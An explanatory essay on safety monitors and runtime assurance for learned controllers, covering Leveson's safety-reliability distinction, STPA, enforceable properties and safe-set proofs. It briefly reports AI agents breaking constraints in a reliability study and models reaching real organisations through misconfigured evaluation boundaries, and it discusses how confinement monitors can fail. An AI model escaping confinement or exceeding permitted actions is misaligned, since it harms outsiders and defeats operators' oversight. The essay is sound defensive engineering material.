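# Safety and reliability in learned control: what a safety monitor can and cannot make acceptable

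## What safety and reliability mean, and how a monitor separates them

Learned control uses a trained policy, usually a neural network, to steer a physical system such as a road vehicle, a drone or a chemical reactor. Training can produce a policy for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for. But nobody can confirm that such a policy is correct by reading it, which matters when it moves something heavy near people. One engineering response is to leave the policy unproven and add a simpler, trusted component, the safety monitor, which checks every action before the machine carries it out and blocks the dangerous ones. Engineers call this practice runtime assurance. It makes sense only if safety and reliability are different properties, because a monitor can prevent harm without making the policy better at its job.

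Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from a whole system in the setting where it operates. Reliability is the probability that a component or a system performs its specified function correctly over a stated time or number of uses. Availability is the share of time in which the system is ready to deliver its service. Reliability is defined only relative to a specified function, but an injury to a pedestrian is harm regardless of what the system was specified to do.

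A small electric vehicle that delivers parcels on residential streets under a learned controller could be safe but unreliable. Suppose it takes wrong turns and gets stuck behind parked vans, so that someone has to fetch it on six of its twenty daily trips, but it always stops in time for people and objects in its path. It harms nobody, and its reliability is 70% per trip. If each rescue takes ten minutes, the vehicle is out of service for one hour a day, so its availability is about 96%. A vehicle that never fails on a trip but spends every second week in the workshop is 100% reliable but only 50% available.

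The same vehicle can fill all four cells of a table.

| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | It completes nearly every delivery and always stops in time. | It always stops in time but often fails to arrive. |
| **Unsafe** | It completes nearly every delivery and now and then hits a pedestrian, because it brakes too late. | It often fails to arrive, and it brakes too late. |

The reliable but unsafe vehicle is the one people misjudge, because an operator who looks only at delivery figures will think it is excellent.

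"Always" is an idealisation here. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, points out that faults are unavoidable, so no system is totally available, reliable or safe, and that engineers should read these terms in a relative, probabilistic sense. A vehicle is safe if the harm it causes is rare and mild enough for people to accept.

The table's distinction between safety and reliability holds even if the specified function includes safety, as in "deliver the parcel without hurting anyone". A reliability figure counts failures without measuring how much harm each one does, and safety depends on both. A vehicle that performs this function on 9,999 trips out of 10,000 and kills someone on the remaining one is very reliable, but a fleet of a thousand such vehicles, each making twenty trips a day, would kill two people a day.

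### Leveson's case for keeping them apart

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the best-known argument for distinguishing safety from reliability. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she states that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", replacing the assumption that accidents will not occur if components or systems do not fail.

Leveson shows that reliability is not sufficient for safety with the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. The crash of the Mars Polar Lander is a better example because it shows how an accident can happen when every part works as required. By Leveson's account, the spacecraft's landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. This noise was normal and expected, but the software engineers had been told that such signals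 meant touchdown, so the software shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their requirements. The designers had missed the interaction between them, and making either part more reliable would not have saved the craft.

Leveson's column in Communications of the ACM adds an example from the European Ariane rockets. The software of the inertial reference system, which tracks a rocket's orientation and movement, was "perfectly safe" in Ariane 4. Engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where it led to an explosion and the loss of a satellite. She concludes that the entire system under the software's control was unsafe, rather than the software itself, which cannot burn or explode on its own. The example shows that a component's good record in one system does not guarantee safety in another. The Mars lander is better evidence for the stronger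 point that harm can occur while every part does what its specification requires.

The other half of the claim, that safety does not require high reliability, rests on fail-safe design, in which engineers arrange the system to end up in a harmless state when a part fails. Leveson also mentions human operators who prevent an accident by ignoring a prescribed procedure that would have caused it. These operators are unreliable by the standard of the procedure. Improving one property can even worsen the other. A stronger pressure tank is more reliable because it bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

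A fail-safe vehicle can be unreliable at delivering parcels and still be safe, but only if its brakes and whatever triggers them rarely fail when needed. Leveson separates a system's mission (produce chemicals, deliver parcels) from the constraints on how it may pursue that mission (poison nobody, hit nobody). In the Communications of the ACM column, she grants an exception for systems whose only goal is safety, where failing to meet the requirements can amount to creating a hazard. A safety monitor comes very close to that exception, since its only purpose is to prevent harm.

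### Rival usages

The main alternative to Leveson's usage comes from the study of dependable computing, whose vocabulary a group of computer scientists worked out over more than two decades. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that users can justifiably trust, and they treat reliability and safety as two of its five attributes. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The other three attributes are availability (readiness for correct service), integrity and maintainability.

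This scheme grades a failure by comparing its harm with the benefit of correct service. A failure is minor if the harm is about as large as the benefit, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude larger or if the two have no common measure. A system is fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. The parcel vehicle's stall behind a van is a minor failure, because the loss is roughly one delivery.

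Avižienis and colleagues also use "failure" more broadly than Leveson, who holds that a component has not failed if it meets its specified requirements, however foolish they are. They say a service fails whenever it departs from what the system was meant to do, even if the specification described that function badly. They accept that, as a result, people may recognise a failure only after the event and may disagree about whether it was one. Leveson therefore describes the Mars lander as an accident without a component failure, while in the dependability vocabulary it is a failure that exposed a fault in the specification, though what the engineers should have done is the same under either description.

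Researchers who estimate probabilities need the distinction between safety and reliability less. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) develop statistical methods for learned classifiers in machines such as underwater vehicles. They explain in a footnote that reliability claims concern the probability of failures, while safety claims concern the probability of safety-relevant failures. Because the statistics are the same in both cases, they use the two words interchangeably for the probability of safety-relevant failures. The distinction still matters before the statistics are applied, when researchers have to decide which failures are safety-relevant.

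In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) count safety as part of reliability but leave it out of their overall reliability score. They study AI agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools, and divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety. By safety they mean only that failures have bounded severity, and they present the scheme as a working way to measure agents, not as a new definition of reliability. The overall score averages the other three dimensions. They exclude safety because violations sit in the tail of the distribution, and an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They treat any worsening in safety as a breach of a hard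 constraint.

The safety score itself follows a standard risk formula:

$$\text{safety} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

Severity takes the value 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks. Few operators would consider these agents interchangeable, which suggests that keeping safety out of the overall average removes only some of the averaging that worried Rabanser and colleagues.

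They ran fifteen models, released over roughly two years, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The newest models broke constraints, such as the rule against unauthorised changes to a booking, markedly less often than older ones, but their consistency across runs hardly improved. So safety and consistency changed separately, even though the researchers classify safety as part of reliability. Another language model judged the violations, which the researchers list as a weakness, so the size of the safety improvement is less certain than its direction.

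### What remains of the disagreement

Most of this dispute is about words, as a test case shows fairly clearly. When the parcel vehicle stalls behind a van, Leveson would call it unreliable but safe. In the dependability vocabulary, it has had a minor failure. For Dong and colleagues, the failure is not safety-relevant. Under the scheme for AI agents, the vehicle has a problem with consistency or robustness but has violated no constraint. All four accounts classify the stall the same way, and they would also agree, in their different terms, about a vehicle that runs someone over.

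Even after terms are translated, there is still disagreement about whether a component can be safe at all. Leveson argues that it cannot, or at least not in any interesting sense. In Communications of the ACM, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun, its reliability and the pull on the trigger are identical, and only the setting determines whether anyone gets hurt. She concludes that engineers cannot show each component to be safe in isolation and then infer that the assembled system is safe.

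The definitions in the dependability taxonomy are more permissive. Avižienis and colleagues define every component as a system in its own right, with the rest of the machine as part of its environment, so nothing in their definitions prevents an engineer from calling a component safe. Companies also have a practical reason to make safety claims about components, because they buy, build and test them long before the whole machine exists. Dong and colleagues meet this need by identifying the hazards of the whole vehicle, setting a safety target for it, and breaking that target down into numerical requirements on the learned component.

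Leveson's objection does not rule out this procedure. She accepts that engineers can usually trace a system-level hazard down to the behaviour of components, but denies that they can reason from the behaviour of components back up to system-level hazards. She seems to be right about this. She also has very little faith in the probabilities, but that is a separate objection. A component can meet a requirement derived from a system-level harm, and the probability that it does so is its reliability. Whether the requirement was correct depends on the street, the speed, the people nearby and the rest of the vehicle. A monitor that works well in a parcel vehicle at walking pace is not necessarily safe in a lorry, for the same reason that the Ariane 4 software was not safe in Ariane 5.

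### The parts of a monitored system

In an ordinary control loop, as the column in Communications of the ACM describes it, a controller compares the current state of a process with its goals and sends signals to actuators, which act on the process. Sensors send back information about the result. Control engineers call this process the plant. For the parcel vehicle, the plant is the body, motors and wheels on a particular street, and the sensors are its cameras, rangefinders and speedometer.

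Runtime assurance splits the controller into three parts. The learned controller takes in sensor readings and outputs an action, such as a speed and a steering angle, which is not assumed to be safe. The safety monitor uses the readings to allow or reject that action. If the monitor rejects it, a trusted fallback controller takes over. The fallback controller is usually much simpler than the learned one, and in the parcel vehicle it might only brake.

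The parts repeat a short cycle many times a second. Suppose the sensors register a speed of 15 kilometres an hour and a child ahead, and the learned controller outputs a command to hold that speed. The monitor computes whether the vehicle could still stop short of the child after one more cycle at that speed. If so, the command goes to the motors. Otherwise, the fallback's braking command replaces it, which counts as an intervention. Engineers call the monitor, together with the rule for replacing or correcting a refused action, a safety filter.

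The monitor does not check the route. If the learned controller chooses the wrong street, the vehicle will drive down it, still stopping for pedestrians. In Leveson's terms, the learned controller pursues the mission and the monitor enforces the constraint. With this division, a bad learned controller delays parcels instead of injuring pedestrians.

The claim to be tested is that an unreliable learned controller is acceptable if the monitor overrides every dangerous action. Read narrowly, this is close to a truism, because an action that never reaches the motors cannot hurt anyone. The difficulty is in ensuring that the monitor overrides every such action, and in determining who would be satisfied with the result. Rabanser and colleagues still list as an open research question whether, for AI agents, small verifiable components around a large unverified one can provide meaningful guarantees.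 The claim leaves three things open.

A monitor can block only what engineers have specified as dangerous, so its protection depends on whether they stated the harm completely. If the parcel vehicle's monitor checks only for collisions, it won't intervene when the vehicle stops on a level crossing or across the doors of a fire station. Leveson writes in Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, and that of the hundreds she has seen in forty years, none came from a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. This is one expert's experience, without a published count behind it, and accident reports don't record the accidents that good code prevented. Still, it is a reason to examine the monitor's requirements closely before assessing how well it was built.

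Another question is whether the monitor is reliable. The parcel vehicle can tolerate a learned controller that fails on six trips in twenty only because the monitor, fallback, brakes and sensors almost never fail when someone is in the way. According to the same column, unsafe control actions most often cause accidents because the controller has a false model of the process: the driver does not see the pedestrian, and so does not brake. A monitor that depends on a dirty camera can miss the pedestrian too. If the learned controller uses the same camera, both can be wrong at once, so the monitor can fail just when the vehicle needs it. The learned controller's quality also matters, because a worse controller gives the monitor more chances to miss something.

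The last is whether the service is good enough. Judged by harm alone, a monitor that refuses every action is faultless, because a vehicle that never leaves the depot hits nobody. Leveson gives the example of a nuclear weapon, where the surest protection against accidental detonation is not to build the bomb. Avižienis and colleagues likewise name availability and safety as attributes that conflict and force designers to make trade-offs. How many deliveries out of twenty are enough is a commercial question when the parcels contain shoes, but if they contain insulin, a patient can come to harm because the vehicle stopped safely three streets away. The learned controller's unreliability is then a safety problem again.

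## Stating the harm: what a monitor can enforce and what it cannot

Building a monitor starts with turning the harms people fear into constraints on the machine. Leveson developed a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start from harm to people and property, work down to the commands of each controller, and ask whether giving or omitting each command could cause harm. Missing commands are harder for a monitor to handle because it cannot supply a missing command by blocking another.

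### From losses to constraints

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as anything unacceptable to the people with a stake in the system, such as a death, damage to property or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. The number of deaths after a nuclear power plant accident depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers do not control. They do control whether radioactive material escapes, so the escape is the hazard. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint, so "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must keep the minimum separation". Leveson and Thomas warn against writing hazards such as "the aircraft experiences unsafe flight", because the phrase does not specify what to prevent. For the same reason, nobody could program a monitor to check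 for it.

This definition of a loss is so broad that it removes the distinction between safety and reliability. One of the handbook's example hazards is a drone that does not complete its surveillance mission, and by that standard a parcel vehicle stuck behind a van is in a hazardous state. STPA lets stakeholders rank their losses, but the builders of a monitored system must also decide which losses the monitor has to prevent and which count only as poor service. If they decide that it has to prevent late parcels, an unreliable learned controller is unacceptable from the start.

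The analysts then draw the control structure, which shows the commands each controller sends and the feedback it receives, and examine the commands one by one. The *STPA Handbook* uses the example of an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically after landing or when the pilots abandon a take-off. Whether braking is safe depends on the context, so the analysts must state in each entry the context that makes it dangerous. A command can be unsafe in four ways, and each one yields a constraint. The constraints below follow Thomas (2020), *STPA Introduction*, in stating what a controller "shall provide" or "shall not provide" under given conditions.

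| How the command is unsafe | Autobrake example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | It does not brake after landing, although the crew armed it. | It shall brake after landing when armed. |
| Present | It brakes during a normal take-off. | It shall not brake during a normal take-off. |
| Badly timed | It brakes too long after touchdown. | It shall brake within a set number of seconds of touchdown. |
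| Of the wrong duration | It releases the brakes while the aircraft is still too fast to taxi. | It shall keep braking down to taxi speed. |

A monitor that can only refuse brake commands could enforce the rule about take-off, but not the other three, which all require the autobrake to brake.

In the last step of STPA, analysts look for why an unsafe command might occur, such as wrong feedback from a sensor. They list the command even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. For runtime assurance, this means listing the learned controller's dangerous commands as though there were no monitor. It also means analysing the monitor as a controller too, since every refusal leaves the plant without a command. For example, if the parcel vehicle is standing on a level crossing and the monitor refuses to let it drive on because someone is walking nearby, the vehicle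 stays in the path of the train.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists found the same division between forbidding and requiring when they tried to prove programs correct. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, used the term "safety property" for a statement that something will not happen and "liveness property" for a statement that something must happen. In his example, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out. It is a safety property that the first process never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program eventually finishes.

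Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both ideas exact. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that ends repeats its final state forever) and a property $P$ as a set of executions. Let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ states of an execution $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a safety property if, for every $\sigma$,

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

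In words, every execution that violates $P$ reaches a point after which no continuation $\beta$ can put things right. The finite stretch up to that point is a "bad prefix", a term that Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, use when they apply this theory to physical machines. A liveness property has no bad prefixes. Every finite beginning $\alpha$ still has some continuation that satisfies it:

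$$\forall \alpha\;\exists \beta:\; \alpha\beta \in P$$

"The vehicle never hits a pedestrian" is a safety property, and a log that ends with an impact is a bad prefix. "Every parcel eventually arrives" is a liveness property. A parcel that has been on the road for a month may still arrive tomorrow, so no log, however long, proves a violation.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property is $\bar{P}$, the smallest safety property that contains $P$. The liveness property contains all executions except those that are in $\bar{P}$ but not in $P$. So a requirement like "deliver the parcel and hit nobody" splits into a part whose violations can be shown from a log and a part whose violations cannot.

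The term "safety property" is misleading, because a safety property need not involve harm. "Serve customers in the order they arrive" is a safety property, but breaking it injures nobody. Harm can also occur when no prohibition is broken, as the autobrake shows.

### What monitors can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a step that would break the rule. Such a monitor observes a single run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. The monitor cannot see future steps, and the run may end at any moment, so it cannot allow a violation on the assumption that later steps will repair it. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. A halting monitor can therefore enforce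 only safety properties, and Schneider points out that it cannot enforce all of them.

His example from electronic commerce also applies to parcels. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except providing the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor could block every turn that takes the parcel vehicle away from its destination, and the vehicle could still sit at the kerb forever.

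A monitor with more powers can enforce somewhat more. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studied monitors that can insert their own actions and suppress the program's. Schneider had considered a monitor that swaps a forbidden step for an acceptable one and found it not materially different from one that halts the program. The monitors in the 2005 paper gain their extra power by holding back a series of actions while the program carries on as if it had performed them, then releasing the whole series once it is complete and valid.

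This is enough to enforce every reasonable "renewal property". An infinite run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid. The property is reasonable if a computer can check any finite run and doing nothing is valid. These include all reasonable safety properties and some liveness properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor enforces the audit rule by withholding all of the program's actions until an audit appears. If none ever does, the monitor releases no actions, and the rule holds only because doing nothing counts as obeying it.

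"Always delivers eventually" resembles another example from Ligatti and colleagues, the rule that a program must eventually release every resource it acquires. Their monitors can enforce this rule for a single resource but not for several with overlapping use. If a vehicle always loads a new parcel before delivering the last one, there may never be a moment when all the deliveries are complete, in which case the monitor would hold everything back forever. If the vehicle carries one parcel at a time, the rule is formally enforceable, because the monitor can withhold the loading until it detects the delivery, then release both. This cannot work on a street, where a vehicle has to load a parcel before it can deliver it. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a monitor cannot simulate an action that needs the outside world to respond, or one whose effect depends on when it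 happens. Nearly every steering or braking command is such an action, so the ability to delay actions adds little to a monitor for a physical machine.

### Why a deadline does not help

An obvious fix is to replace "eventually" with a time limit. "Delivers within ten minutes" is formally a safety property, because ten minutes without a delivery is a bad prefix. A vehicle that never moves violates this property after ten minutes, which contradicts the common simplification, repeated in the newsletter *Computer Things*, that a system satisfies all safety properties by doing nothing.

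A monitor that only blocks actions cannot guarantee that nobody waits more than a set number of seconds for a resource. Schneider noted that such a monitor can stop a program but cannot stop time. If the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the count runs out, but that does not help whoever is waiting.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into a general test by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failed attempt, because it can refuse logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of a request. At the end of the third unit the run is still valid,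 because the delivery could yet come, so the monitor has no reason to intervene before the next clock tick breaks the rule. Both rules are safety properties, but the bad prefix of the first ends in a login, which the monitor can prevent, while that of the second ends in a clock tick, which it can only observe.

A monitor could prevent late deliveries by refusing every order, but it would also stop vehicles that would have arrived on time. Basin and colleagues rule this out by requiring that a monitor not interfere with compliant runs.

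Collisions are a problem under the same test because the vehicle's motion completes the bad prefix, and a vehicle at speed keeps moving after the monitor has blocked all further commands. The parcel vehicle's monitor therefore enforces a stricter rule, which forbids any command after which the vehicle could no longer stop in time. The monitor can enforce this rule because a command completes the violation, and the monitor can refuse commands. This approach depends on having a fallback that can satisfy the rule, in this case braking.

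Under a stricter version of the ten-minute rule, the monitor would refuse any action after which the fallback could no longer complete the delivery in time. That works if the fallback can drive the route by itself, but then the operator already has a trusted controller that delivers parcels, and the learned one can only improve on it. Abate and colleagues use this structure for physical machines. Their backup controller must be able to satisfy the whole safety property from its home region onwards, even one such as returning to a place periodically. They exclude liveness properties because guaranteeing one seems to them essentially the same problem as designing the controller.

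A monitored system can guarantee that a task gets done if the task has a time limit and is simple enough for the fallback to do. The monitor's ability to block actions contributes little to that guarantee.

### When withholding is the harm

An insulin pump needs such a guarantee. Insulin lowers blood sugar, and too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. But people with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin themselves, so if the pump stops for long enough, their blood sugar rises and they can develop ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also kill.

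Suppose a learned controller proposes a dose every five minutes, and a monitor cuts the dose to zero whenever it predicts that blood sugar will fall below a lower limit $L$. Writing $G(t)$ for blood sugar at time $t$, the monitor enforces

$$G(t) \ge L$$

Judged by this constraint alone, the best possible pump is one that never delivers any insulin. The patient would be in hospital within days. A safe pump has to satisfy a constraint on both sides:

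$$L \le G(t) \le U$$

Both halves are safety properties, since a reading outside either limit is a bad prefix. Schneider saw no obstacle to using his monitors in safety-critical systems, because such systems mostly have to enforce safety properties. The pump fits that description, but a monitor that can only refuse doses protects against at most one of its two dangers. Refusing a dose removes a cause of low blood sugar. The patient's own metabolism carries them past $U$ when no dose is given, and the monitor then has no command to refuse.

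The upper limit therefore requires a fallback that delivers insulin, perhaps a fixed background dose set by a doctor. The probability that the pump delivers at least that dose through the night is then a safety requirement as well as a reliability figure. The learned controller can still perform poorly in other ways. If it lets blood sugar vary between the limits when a better controller would hold it steady, the patient gets a worse service, though over the years the difference between worse service and harm is less clear. How much of the controller's reliability counts as safety depends on where $L$ and $U$ lie and how long a reading may stay near them.

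The constraint must also account for time. Low blood sugar can become dangerous within minutes, whereas the harm from missing insulin usually takes hours to develop, so withholding insulin for a while is often the right response. Engineers might add a rule such as "never withhold insulin for more than two hours at a time" (an illustrative figure). The current blood sugar reading does not show how long insulin has been withheld, so the monitor also needs a timer. Once the timer's value is part of the state, the rule is again a condition on states. Schneider's monitors handle history the same way, by storing a summary of the past in a few variables.

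The two rules can also conflict. After two hours without insulin, the patient's blood sugar may still be low, perhaps because of exercise or an earlier large dose. Giving insulin then risks breaking the lower limit, but withholding it breaks the time limit. A pump that delivers only insulin cannot raise blood sugar, so its designers must either decide in advance which rule takes priority or have the pump alert someone who can act, for example with an alarm that prompts the patient to eat.

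### Harms that are hard to write as states

Distance to a pedestrian and blood sugar are measurable. AI agents that act on the internet, for example through a browser or an email account, can cause harms with no obvious measurement, such as entering a computer without permission, leaking a confidential document or deceiving a customer. Whether a login is an intrusion depends on whether the computer's owner has agreed to it, and that agreement may not appear in any data the monitor receives.

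STPA is still useful for such systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to the most advanced AI systems, starting from losses and hazards, and recommends it for both new designs and systems already in operation. But STPA produces constraints in words, and somebody must still convert each one into a test that a monitor can run. Schneider illustrates how hard this can be with the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a certain file. The monitor enforces the rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message. Nobody is likely to list them all for an agent that can write and run its own programs.

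Whether a message leaks a secret can depend on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and so on runs that never took place. Schneider therefore does not class the rule against such leaks as a property of individual runs, and no monitor of the kind he studied can enforce exactly that rule. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as sending nothing after reading anything confidential. But a stricter rule also blocks harmless messages, and in the extreme case it forbids the agent from doing anything.

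A monitor can rarely wait to see how things turn out, either. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, see what the program does with the reply, and then decide that the email should never have gone out, because by then the recipient has read it.

Operators usually confine an agent instead of defining every harm it could do to outsiders. They keep it inside a test environment and forbid all contact with anything beyond. In STPA terms, they treat the agent's escape as the hazard, as the nuclear engineers do with radioactive material. A monitor can check whether a connection crosses the boundary, but the check depends on the operators having drawn the boundary correctly. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, disclosed that its models had reached real organisations during evaluations with misconfigured boundaries. A monitor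 that takes its definition of "inside" from the same faulty configuration would classify such contact as permitted.

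## Computing the safe set and building the monitor

Suppose a vehicle is one metre from a wall, moving towards it at 8 m/s (about 29 km/h), and its brakes can slow it by at most 4 m/s². It needs 8 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever its controller does, at about 7.5 m/s even under full braking. A monitor that checks only for the failure set, the states that count as harm, will not react until the impact. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no constraint now can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

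Looking further ahead does not solve the problem by itself. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular design in which the monitor simulates the learned controller for a fixed time and calls the fallback if the simulation reaches a failure. Suppose the vehicle is coasting at 8 m/s and the monitor looks half a second ahead. The monitor reacts 4 metres from the wall, and even with the fallback braking as hard as it can, the vehicle hits the wall at 5.7 m/s. Looking a second and a half ahead would prevent the crash at this speed. But for any fixed lookahead, there is a system in which the monitor reacts too late, as the paper shows with a toy example. One action leads from a harmless state to a second state, and every action from there leads to failure. Adding more states before the failure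 can delay it beyond any given lookahead, but it remains unavoidable. Miller and colleagues also tested such monitors on simulated vehicles and aircraft. They report that safety violations are rare overall, but that it is common to find scenarios in which a monitor allows one.

### The safe set

The monitor therefore has to check whether the system can still avoid failure, which requires a definition. Let $x$ be the state of the system, $u$ an action from the set $U$ that the actuators can carry out, $f(x,u)$ the state one time step later, and $F$ the failure set. A set of states $S$ is a safe set if

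$$S \cap F = \emptyset \quad\text{and}\quad \forall x \in S\;\exists u \in U:\; f(x,u) \in S$$

$S$ contains no failure states, and from every state in $S$, at least one available action keeps the system in $S$. Control engineers call a set with the second property controlled-invariant.

A system usually has many safe sets. Their union is also a safe set, because each state in it belongs to one of the original sets and has an action that keeps the system in that set. So there is always a largest safe set, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the viability kernel. From any state outside it, the system eventually fails whatever actions are taken. If an endless sequence of actions could avoid failure from such a state, the states along the way would form a safe set, and the largest safe set would already include them.

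For a vehicle driving straight at a wall, the state consists of the distance $d$ to the wall and the speed $v$, and the failure set is $d < 0$. Braking at $b$ m/s² stops the vehicle in $v^2/(2b)$ metres, and nothing else it can do stops it sooner. With $b = 4$, the largest safe set is

$$S = \left\{(d,v):\; d \ge \frac{v^2}{2\cdot 4}\right\}$$

At 8 m/s the vehicle must be at least 8 metres from the wall. If it is closer than that at this speed, it has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it, so the monitor has to act at the boundary of $S$, before the vehicle reaches the wall.

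Engineers cannot combine safe sets for different harms just by taking their overlap. When the parcel vehicle is caught on a level crossing between a pedestrian and a train, its state can be in both safe sets even though no single action keeps it in both. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with separate monitors for the ground and for a forbidden zone. If both threaten at once, the aircraft climbs away from the ground first and may enter the zone while doing so. Engineers either find one safe set for all the harms together, which takes more computation, or decide beforehand which harm the system should accept in a conflict.

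### The guarantee and its proof

The monitor predicts the next state under the learned controller's proposed action. If that state is in $S$, the action goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback supplies an action that keeps the system in $S$. The definition of $S$ ensures that such an action exists.

The guarantee follows by induction. Let $x_0$ be the starting state and $x_k$ the state after $k$ steps.

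1. The starting state $x_0$ is in $S$.
2. Suppose $x_k$ is in $S$. The executed action $u_k$ is either a proposal that passed the check or the fallback's replacement. Either way, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k)$ is in $S$.
3. So every $x_k$ is in $S$, and since $S$ contains no failures, the system never fails.

Miller and colleagues prove the same result for a monitor with one fixed fallback. The proof holds however the learned controller chooses its proposals, even if they are random or an attacker has put a sticker on a road sign to make the network command full acceleration. Engineers can also retrain the network without redoing the proof. Hobbs and colleagues count this among the main practical advantages of runtime assurance, but they add that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller.

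Suppose the vehicle is 9 metres from the wall at 8 m/s, can accelerate at 2 m/s², and receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the learned controller proposes full acceleration, the vehicle covers

$$8 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.81 \text{ m}$$

during the step and ends it at 8.2 m/s, from which it needs $8.2^2/8 = 8.405$ m to stop. That makes 9.215 m in total, which is more than the 9 m available, so the monitor refuses. Coasting takes 0.8 m for the step and 8 m for the stop. The total is 8.8 m, so the monitor allows it. One step later the vehicle is 8.2 m away, still at 8 m/s. Coasting again would need the same 8.8 m, so the monitor refuses and the fallback brakes.

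Even a learned controller that commands full acceleration at every step cannot crash this vehicle. The spare distance, $d - v^2/8$, is the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. Full braking does not reduce it, but each burst of acceleration that the monitor permits uses up at least 1.5 centimetres. Eventually too little is left for another burst, so the vehicle comes to rest less than 1.5 centimetres from the wall and stays there.

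A real vehicle would need to stop farther from the wall than this, because the proof assumes more than any real machine provides. The prediction $f$ and the measured state must both be correct. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who can falsify the monitor's distance reading. The system also has to start inside $S$, so safety isn't guaranteed if the monitor is switched on when the vehicle is already too close. The monitor and the fallback must both finish their work within every step.

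### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture of Danbing Seto and Lui Sha applies the proof most directly. Engineers start with a fallback controller that they trust and look for a set of states that the system never leaves while the fallback is running. This condition is stricter than controlled invariance, because the fallback's own action must keep the system in the set. A fallback that brakes at only 2 m/s² needs 16 metres to stop from 8 m/s, so its safe set is much smaller than the largest possible one.

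While the machine runs, the monitor applies the rule above, making one prediction and checking whether the predicted state is in the safe set. Most of the work is in finding that set beforehand. For the braking vehicle, school physics is enough. For machines that are harder to analyze, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that never rises while the fallback is in control. The states where this quantity is below a chosen level form a set that the machine cannot leave under the fallback. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a damped mass on a spring must keep its position and its speed between −1 and 1. The permitted states form a square, and the Lyapunov function gives an ellipse that covers about 69% of it. Some of the states outside the ellipse are also safe, but the monitor will treat them as dangerous.

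*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) builds a version of Simplex into a programming framework for robots. Every $\Delta$ seconds, its monitor computes which states the robot could reach in the next $2\Delta$ seconds under any actions, without examining the learned controller's proposal. It calls the fallback if any of those states lies outside the safe set. The monitor looks $2\Delta$ seconds ahead because it will not check again for $\Delta$ seconds, and the fallback may need up to $\Delta$ more before it acts.

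For the vehicle at 8 m/s with $\Delta = 0.1$ s, the worst case is full acceleration for 0.2 seconds. The vehicle would travel 1.64 m in that time and then need another 8.82 m to stop, so the fallback takes over at any distance below 10.46 m, even if the learned controller was about to brake. The basic algorithm, which checks the proposed command itself, would let the vehicle coast at 9 m. SOTER is more cautious, but it needs no information about the learned controller except the range of commands it can send.

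The learned controller regains control once the robot is in a smaller region from which no sequence of actions could take it out of the safe set within $2\Delta$. Desai and colleagues prove that the robot then always stays in the safe set, provided the fallback can keep it there indefinitely and every component runs on schedule.

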